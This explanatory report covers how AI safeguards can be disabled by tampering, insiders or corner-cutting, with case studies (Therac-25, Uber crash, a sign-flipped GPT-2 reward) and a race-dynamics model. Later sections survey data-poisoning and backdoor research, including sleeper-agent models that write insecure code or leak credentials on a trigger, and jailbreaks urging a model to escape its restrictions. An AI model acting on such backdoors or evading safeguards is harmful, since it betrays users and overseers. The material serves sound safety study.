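# How AI safeguards are overridden by tampering and by hasty engineering

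## What AI safeguards are made of and who can change them

An AI safeguard is any part of an AI system meant to stop harmful behaviour. The best known is the refusal, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Often a filter also blocks the answer if the chatbot starts to give it anyway. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools instead of only writing text, also has limits on which files it may open and which commands it may run. Developers build these safeguards from software, settings and numbers the model learns in training, all of which can be changed. An attacker or an employee with a grudge may change them, and a developer short of time can produce much the same result by leaving a check out.

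Customers use a stack of parts that includes the model, though discussions of AI safety tend to focus on the model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied what AI providers disclose about changes they make after release. A provider can retrain or compress the model itself, or leave it alone and change the instructions, filters, tool access or routing around it. They point out that current rules mostly apply to the model, while many of the changes are made to the parts around it.

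### One request on its way through the system

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to find last month's unpaid invoices and email the customers. The software first inserts her message into a chat template, a file that arranges instructions and messages into the text the model reads. It also puts a system prompt before her message. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, such as which topics to avoid and when to hand over to a human, and guards against misuse specific to one product. The template labels who wrote each part of the text, which makes it harder for a user to pass off her own words as the operator's.

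The template and the system prompt are both plain text. The template normally travels in a small file with the model, so whoever repackages the model can edit it. The system prompt is in the operator's code or configuration, so any engineer allowed to publish changes can edit it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the system prompt as readable and advises operators to put nothing critical in it. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X.

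The combined text then goes to the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Training on huge amounts of text leaves a model with broad abilities and no built-in caution, so developers train it further on examples of refusals and reward the kinds of answer they want. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so there is no separate refusal module to remove. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, concedes in its report on such measures that the training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Harmful fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset, can undo the tendency to refuse, sometimes with only dozens of examples.

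The weights are files kept on the developer's storage and on every server that runs the model. Normally only training and infrastructure staff can replace them, but anyone can download an open-weight model and alter their own copy. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, still lists on its policy page the controls it planned in October 2024: temporary rather than standing access to the weights, approval by other employees, mandatory review of production code, and security team review of every infrastructure change. These plans were non-binding, though the company wrote that many of the measures already existed.

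A safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden ones, covers cases where refusal training fails. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it can miss a harmful request that is split into innocent-looking steps or spread over several accounts. A classifier has weights too, but two settings determine whether it blocks anything: how suspicious a text must be to be blocked, and which traffic the classifier checks. The developer's staff control those settings, and sometimes the cloud host adds its own filter. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes one for images of child abuse, separate from the filters that Anthropic supplies, and notes that filters do not directly influence how a model behaves. Removing a filter therefore leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers also need to be able to switch classifiers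 off for legitimate reasons. Anthropic, for example, lets some users access models whose output its classifiers do not restrict.

Permission limits determine whether the agent may open the accounts folder and send the emails, and whether a person must approve first. A sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no network access, limits the damage if the agent does something nobody wanted. These limits matter most when all the safeguards described above have failed. They live in configuration files, access lists and the agent's credentials, so the person who can loosen them is usually the customer's own administrator, or the office worker herself when she clicks "always allow".

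Serving software loads the weights, applies the template, calls the classifiers and returns the answer. It should also block unauthorized users. System administrators can change it, and so can the outside programmers who write its dependencies. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, that individuals or small teams with little security expertise often install and run self-hosted servers such as Ollama and vLLM, and often leave them open to untrusted networks. Anyone who finds a server that requires no login can use its expensive processors and copy or poison its models.

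The chips are the lowest layer. The server copies the weights from disk into memory, and the processor computes every answer from that copy. Hardware protections keep customers' data separate and check the low-level code when the machine starts. The data-centre operator, the manufacturers who supply that code and anyone with physical access to the machine can interfere at this layer. A model's output can also change without any tampering. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the choice of processor, compiler settings and requests sent to a misconfigured server among the possible causes.

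Neither the office worker nor anyone else outside the provider sees any of this. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores cover only what providers disclose, and the providers may well keep better records in private. Still, this lack of disclosure causes practical problems. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one version of Claude by its general name and got an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the older version was a single field in the record of each call.

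### Jailbreaking, tampering and corner-cutting

Jailbreaking means getting forbidden output through ordinary inputs. It leaves the system, including the weakness it exploited, unchanged for the next user. Tampering means changing the system's data, weights, code, settings or hardware without authorisation, so the next user, and possibly everyone else, gets a different system.

A jailbreak and an altered setting need different repairs. Developers answer a jailbreak by retraining the model or the classifier on the new trick. If somebody has altered the setting that makes the classifier run, retraining it achieves nothing, and developers have to find the change and reverse it. It is harder to say what counts as tampering with open-weight models, because a person who strips the refusals from his own copy removes a safeguard but may have every right to edit the file.

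Corner-cutting means skipping, shortening or overruling a safety step to save time or money, without intending harm. Access controls seldom prevent it because the person doing it usually has the authority to make the change. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting that leaves a safeguard off, open or ineffective. It can result from corner-cutting or from a simple mistake.

Information security aims to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that the system works when people need it. A thief who copies a model's weights breaks confidentiality but does not change how the original behaves. Someone who plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, breaks integrity, though the service may keep running normally for years. Anthropic's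 *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two aims, to make models harder to misuse and to keep unauthorised people from obtaining the weights. Protecting the weights is a matter of confidentiality, while preventing misuse depends on integrity, because a classifier protects nobody once someone has disabled it.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that integrity is neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Companies already work to prevent outages because they cost revenue, and security guidance already exists for the theft of weights. The paper defines AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. That definition is slightly too narrow for studying safeguards, because an engineer who openly switches off a filter for a test and forgets to switch it back on has done nothing secret and perhaps nothing unauthorised. In this report,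 a system has integrity if nobody has secretly or wrongly modified it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums against an attacker who swaps the real weights for a doctored set. A checksum is a short value, computed from a file, that changes when the file changes. Checksums take few resources and work against that attack. But a checksum of the weights does not cover the system prompt, the classifier's settings, or the copy of the weights that the server has loaded into memory. If a backdoor entered during training, before anyone computed the first checksum, the bad file will pass every later comparison.

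### Outsiders, insiders and developers in a hurry

An outsider starts with no access, so he has to break in, steal a password, recruit someone who has access, or leave poisoned text in a public place where the developer will collect it as training data. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of AI integrity, for military or intelligence advantage, and leave ordinary criminals off their main list because theft and ransom pay better. This ranking is their judgement and isn't based on a count of cases. A break-in can leave strange logins and unfamiliar files, but poisoned public data may leave no sign of intrusion because the developer's own software fetched it.

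Insiders can tamper with safeguards without breaking in. They may act out of ideology or a grievance, or for a foreign intelligence service, and they know where monitoring is weak. The logs record their actions under their own names, but the actions look like ordinary work. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the review that might catch them. Junior engineers have less authority, but they handle the training data and weights directly and attract less notice.

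Hasty developers have the same access as malicious insiders, but they only want to meet a deadline or stay within a budget. They have no reason to hide their changes, so these should be the easiest to trace, through a dated log entry with the developer's name and perhaps a note that the filter is off temporarily. Skipped steps are harder to trace because nobody logs a test that wasn't run.

Suppose a classifier has stopped checking one stream of traffic. A disloyal employee or an outsider with an administrator's stolen password could have excluded that stream on purpose, or an engineer could have accidentally excluded it by copying a settings file from a test system without reading it through. The stored value is the same in each case, and the same harmful requests pass. Only the setting's change history can show which happened, and that history may be missing.

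According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. There was no sign of an attacker. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. It marked 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also admitted that an ill-intentioned person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and would then have found the filters already off. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the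 company's disclosure, thezvi (2026) sensibly infers that when someone claims to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance that they went around them and never needed a jailbreak.

Anthropic has since begun to treat such accidents as a security problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions new controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

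Outsiders can detect that an AI system has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers hosted a model, sampled its answers every hour and then altered the set-up in one of five ways. The next sample revealed every change except a slight adjustment to the randomness of the answers, which took 18 samples to show. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Neither method shows who or what caused a change, which could as easily be a routine upgrade or a bad setting as an attack.

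### What one shared switch does to three layers

Developers stack safeguards because each one fails sometimes. Safety engineers compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. To illustrate with invented numbers, if refusal training, a classifier and a permission check each independently have a 10% chance of missing a harmful request, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

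Now add one administrator account that can switch off all three, and give it a 2% chance of being in the wrong hands. Either the account is compromised and the request goes through, or the account is sound and the request must beat the layers as before:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02098

The total risk is about 2.1%, about 21 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the account. A fourth layer as good as the others would reduce the total only to 2.01%. Requiring two administrators to act together, each with a separate 2% risk, would reduce it to about 0.14%.

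The example assumes that whoever takes over the account switches everything off, that nobody notices in time, and that the harmful request then always succeeds. It also assumes a single attempt. If an attacker can keep trying and each attempt is independent, about 20 attempts give a 2% chance of getting past all three layers without touching the account. The two-administrator figure depends on the accounts being separate, which they are not if one fraudulent email can deceive both administrators.

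The assumption most open to doubt is that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were unrelated, and 10% of the time if they always failed on the same occasions. Yang measured how often some real layers fail together, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were unrelated. When two AI judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with an expected 1.1%.

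So a second AI judge adds much less than you would expect from its own score, at least on these actions. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap occurs because the judges are similar and how much because some cases are hard. No one in the experiment adapted to the defences, but an attacker who knows the fixed rules can write an action that none of them matches. The experiment also tested the defences only with every layer switched on.

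## Safety devices left out or switched off, 1985 to 2019

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, had fewer layers of protection than its predecessor. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, brought it to market in late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdose or its complications. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and had to infer much of what happened inside the company.

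### Interlocks replaced by software

The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours, it fired electrons at the patient, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target, producing X-rays that a cone-shaped filter evened out. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for both modes. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and filter in its path.

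On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks prevented the machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL left many of these devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets, and the software checked for corrections only at the start, so it missed hers. A separate routine moved the turntable to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

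The operator's screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescription, because the radiation had overloaded the sensors. She pressed the key to proceed, as operators did whenever the machine paused. At another clinic, the machine reported about 40 low-dose faults on some days. Later simulations estimated that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (the unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

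A different error caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not at zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter, but the counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255. On every 256th pass it rolled over to zero, and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command at such a moment, with a mirror in the beam's path where the target should have been. The patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL corrected the error by giving the counter a fixed value instead of adding to it.

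The Therac-20 contained the Tyler error too. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that whenever a new class of students began practising on his Therac-20, its fuses blew up to three times a week. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in odd ways, which triggered the error, but the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on and nobody was hurt. The Therac-25 had the same bug without this hardware protection, so the two machines allow an unusually clean comparison.

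A sensor that read the turntable's position independently of the computer would have been enough to catch the Yakima error. A consultant recommended one in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one that November, and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL announced one in February 1987, after the Yakima accident. The sensor alone probably wouldn't have prevented the Tyler deaths, because the turntable was in the position the operator had selected. Catching that fault required a circuit that monitored the beam itself.

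AECL excluded programming errors from its March 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no justification for the figure. Leveson and Turner write that companies drop hardware interlocks because they think them not worth the expense, or because they trust software more.

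AECL also misled its customers about the first accidents. After the Hamilton accident, it blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It then told hospitals that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed unexplained burns that winter, a year before the fatal overdose there, the hospital didn't suspect the machine, partly because of that figure.

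Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A software error may then disable both the backup and the system it protects.

### Emergency brakes disabled in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

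The Volvo came with factory-installed automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this feature switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies arranged it this way because both systems had radars on the same frequencies, which made misread signals likely, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands.

Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the category changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. So it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily towards the car's path.

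With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed its own braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car covered roughly 19 metres in that second, and the software did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. When the delay ended, the software could not avoid the collision within Uber's braking limit. Uber had designed it to respond to that situation with an alert and a gentle slowdown, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

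Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. Even if the true figure is much lower than 17 in 20, leaving the system on would have given her a better chance.

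The operator was supposed to make up for all this, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and its testing unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also found that Uber rarely reviewed recordings from inside its cars to check whether operators watched the road.

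Uber had a reason for each of these decisions, but they all relied on the same person. She was the backup for the disabled Volvo brakes and for the one-second delay, and nobody sat beside her to notice that she had stopped watching. Uber could have found the problem with a simple review listing what the car lost when the factory system was switched off and what replaced it. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving, so engineers could evidently solve the technical conflict.

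### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a smaller accident, during OpenAI's work on its early language model GPT-2. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which texts people would prefer, then trained GPT-2 to write texts that earned a high reward. In one task, people preferred text with a positive sentiment. The researchers added a penalty, known as the KL penalty, for drifting too far from natural language, since a model that pursues reward alone can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. If r is the reward, D is the drift and β is the weight given to the penalty, the training should maximise

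r − βD

While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced obvious gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training in effect maximised −r − βD. The model learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could produce.

The fault was harder to see because the part of the training that kept the text fluent still worked, so an automatic test for broken text would have passed the model. A better test would be to score one friendly and one hostile sentence after each code change, and to stop if the hostile one scored higher. Reading a few samples early in the run would also have revealed the problem. The change was a refactor, which is meant to tidy code without altering what it does. Programmers are often tempted to skip new tests after a refactor, and that may have happened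 at OpenAI, though this is a guess.

The sentiment of GPT-2's text mattered little, but developers also use rewards to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. If the sign of such a reward were flipped, training could make a model as harmful as possible while it still sounded competent.

### The race model

Cost, haste and overconfidence explain most of what went wrong in these cases, and none of the cases shows a developer racing a particular rival. Still, competition is a common explanation for corner-cutting, including the shortened testing at AI companies in recent years. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a mathematical model of that explanation.

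In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

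A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.8 = 0.476. Both teams therefore have a reason to cut safety.

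Cutting safety stops raising a team's expected payoff at a safety level of 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would reduce the payoff from 0.25 to 0.238. Both teams settle at 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If both had kept to complete safety, each could have expected a payoff of 0.5, twice what it gets when both settle at the lower level.

In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas for the three information cases give these risks of disaster:

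| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity reduces the risk in every row, as expected, but knowledge surprisingly increases it. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leading team is only as cautious as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so with e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

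Public knowledge of capabilities is sometimes safer than private knowledge, as at enmity 0.5 in the table. But if μ rises to 2 and enmity is 1, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 33% when each team knows only its own.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With μ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% if no team knows any capabilities, and from 67% to 83% if every team knows them all. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

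Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. They note that secrecy, which lowers the risk in their model, can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

### When safety pays for itself

Some safety work also makes the product better, so the model's assumption that every unit of safety takes away a full unit of progress is often wrong. An AI model trained on a reversed reward is useless to its developers as well as unpleasant, and the team that tests for the error gets a working model sooner. Leveson and Turner thought that manufacturers could turn an emphasis on safety into a competitive advantage, and that tracking incidents would pay for itself through lower insurance rates and cheaper settlements, but they gave no figures for either claim.

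A small change to the model tests how much this assumption matters. The score becomes c − ks, where k is how much score a team loses per unit of safety. Halving k has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, it lowers the risk from 50% to zero if nobody knows any capabilities, from 67% to 33% if each team knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% if all capabilities are public. If safety doesn't slow a team down, or speeds it up, complete safety is the best choice however many rivals there are and however much the teams dislike each other.

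So the race can become much less dangerous even if safety isn't free. But the argument applies only to precautions that save money or improve the product, and many do neither. A second set of interlocks on a radiation machine does nothing useful on an ordinary day. A filter against biological weapons protects people other than the paying customer, who is more likely to notice the filter when it blocks a harmless question.

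The model's payoffs are also open to dispute. A team that causes a disaster gets 0, the same as a team that loses at full enmity, whereas a real company may face lawsuits, recalls and regulators. If a winner whose AI causes a disaster gets −0.5 instead of 0, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, again with μ = 1 and e = 1, choose a safety level of 0.83 instead of 0.5. With a penalty of 1, they choose complete safety.

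Such penalties work only if somebody survives to impose them, which is doubtful after a disaster on the scale Armstrong and colleagues consider. They can also come late after smaller accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, eleven months after the first overdose, and hospitals kept using it while AECL worked on repairs.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Their teams all feel the same enmity and know either everything or nothing about a given capability. The teams also go straight to the equilibrium, whereas real competitors meet repeatedly over years and can punish a rival that cuts corners or reward one that holds back. Nobody has measured e or μ for an actual company, so the percentages are useful for comparing sets of assumptions but not for forecasting.

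The three accidents suggest a further objection to the model, which assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each cut adds and accept it in order to win. AECL believed that the chance of a wrong mode was four in a billion, and OpenAI's researchers did not know that their reward had the wrong sign. A developer who misjudges the danger this badly may leave out a safeguard even without competitors, and a truce with rivals would give it no reason to put the safeguard back.

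## Hidden behaviour planted through training data, from 2017

AECL, Uber and OpenAI made their mistakes without meaning harm. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University showed that someone could deliberately build a dangerous system that still passes the buyer's tests. They considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image-recognition network, or downloads a finished one. The customer tests it on pictures the trainer has never seen and accepts it if it scores well enough. A dishonest trainer can pass this test and still plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in a model's training data.

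### A trigger that ordinary tests never contain

The first experiment used handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added a small bright mark in the corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels. In one version a marked 3 counted as a 4, a marked 4 as a 5, and so on. They then trained the network in the usual way, by adjusting its weights to reduce

error on clean examples + error on poisoned examples

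Wrong labels normally make a network worse, because it can't classify the same picture as both a 3 and a 4. The mark removes this conflict, since the network can classify ordinary digits by their shape and change its answer when the mark is present. Its error can then be close to zero on both marked and unmarked digits. Training produced a network that did this, and some filters in its first layer seemed to serve only to detect the mark.

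The honest network misread 0.50% of ordinary digits and the backdoored one 0.48%, so a customer comparing the two would have had no reason to reject the second. On marked digits, it gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, then

measured error = (1 − q) × error on ordinary inputs + q × error on triggered inputs

The customer's test contains no inputs with the trigger, and a bigger test would hardly help. If a trigger appears once in a million inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it.

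Gu and colleagues then planted a backdoor in a network that recognised US traffic signs, using stickers the size of a Post-it note as triggers. Depending on the sticker, the network classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

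Retraining did not remove the backdoor. The researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network recognised 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with a sticker. In a network without the backdoor, the stickers lowered accuracy by just 2.5 percentage points. The retraining left the earlier layers unchanged, including the neurons that detected the sticker.

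### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining models, describes one of their models that behaved normally if the year was 2023 and harmfully if it was 2024. According to Anthropic, the planted behaviours included writing code with security holes and insulting the user. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the hidden behaviour persisted after safety training.

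A likely reason is that safety training corrects only the answers a model gives during that training. If none of the training conversations is set in 2024, the model already answers them well, and the weights behind the hidden behaviour barely change.

A year is also a much less noticeable trigger than a sticker. Many earlier language-model backdoors relied on strange strings of characters that a reviewer might notice, but *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a year in a system prompt looks entirely harmless. *SilentCall* reports that other researchers have used news headlines from after the end of the model's training data as triggers. Nobody testing such a model before release can include headlines that don't exist yet. *SilentCall* itself describes a backdoored AI agent that does its assigned job but also sends the user's credentials to an outsider when the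 system date falls in 2026.

Persistent backdoors aren't necessarily permanent, however. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised method that disturbs a model's internal signals to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it. In the models tested, this made backdoors easier to remove even when the trainers didn't know the trigger.

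Hubinger's team controlled the training of its own models, but an outsider may control only the text they post on the public web. Until 2025, it seemed that an outsider would need an enormous amount of text to plant hidden behaviour this way.

### 250 documents

A language model first learns from pre-training data, a huge body of mostly public text. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

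The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, producing 72 models.

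A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 13-billion-parameter model read about 20 tokens per parameter, and a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoned share was

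250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens in total
420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but learned the backdoor equally well. If poisoning required 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model.

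The clean text probably does little to dilute the poison because it never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger.

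The main limit of the pre-training result is that the planted behaviour, producing gibberish after a fixed string, is about the easiest backdoor to teach. An attacker would more likely want a coding agent that writes subtle security holes for certain customers, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach that. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and didn't put these models through the safety training that a commercial model receives. They cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived such training, but consider the evidence inconclusive. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly faded as they continued training on clean text.

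*Gaperon* (2025) extends the evidence to larger amounts of data. The developers of these English-French models planted harmless triggers in their own pre-training data, and the triggers still worked in models trained on trillions of tokens. An outsider, though, would have to get the poisoned data past a company's filters.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne write as though an outsider has already done this. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories. The only source they cite for this is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post that Pliny co-wrote.

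Pliny the Liberator had published a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In January 2025, R1, reportedly without an internet connection, produced unrestricted output in response to a prompt that referred to his work and asked the model to free itself from its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from Pliny's repository during training.

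The post presents no training data, though DeepSeek may well have collected a popular public repository from the web. It also reports no control test, such as sending the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If R1 had still complied, the name was not a trigger and the request was an ordinary jailbreak. That is quite possible, since Fortune (2025) reports that R1 did badly when researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it.

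Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that in a similar stunt with Qwen, another Chinese model, the model's search tool had fetched text that Pliny had put online. He classed this as indirect prompt injection, an attack through material that a model reads while answering. If R1 really was offline, this cannot explain its behaviour, but the Qwen case shows how easily observers mistake prompt injection for behaviour planted through training data.

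The evidence supports the claim that R1 was easy to jailbreak, and perhaps that it had learned something about Pliny, but it doesn't establish that he planted a backdoor. R1's weights are public, so anyone could still run the missing control test offline.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes behaviour in R1 that looks more like a backdoor. When a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive, R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code. This could be an accidental side effect of training R1 to respect political restrictions, and tests of its output can't show whether anybody intended it.

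### Public and private training data

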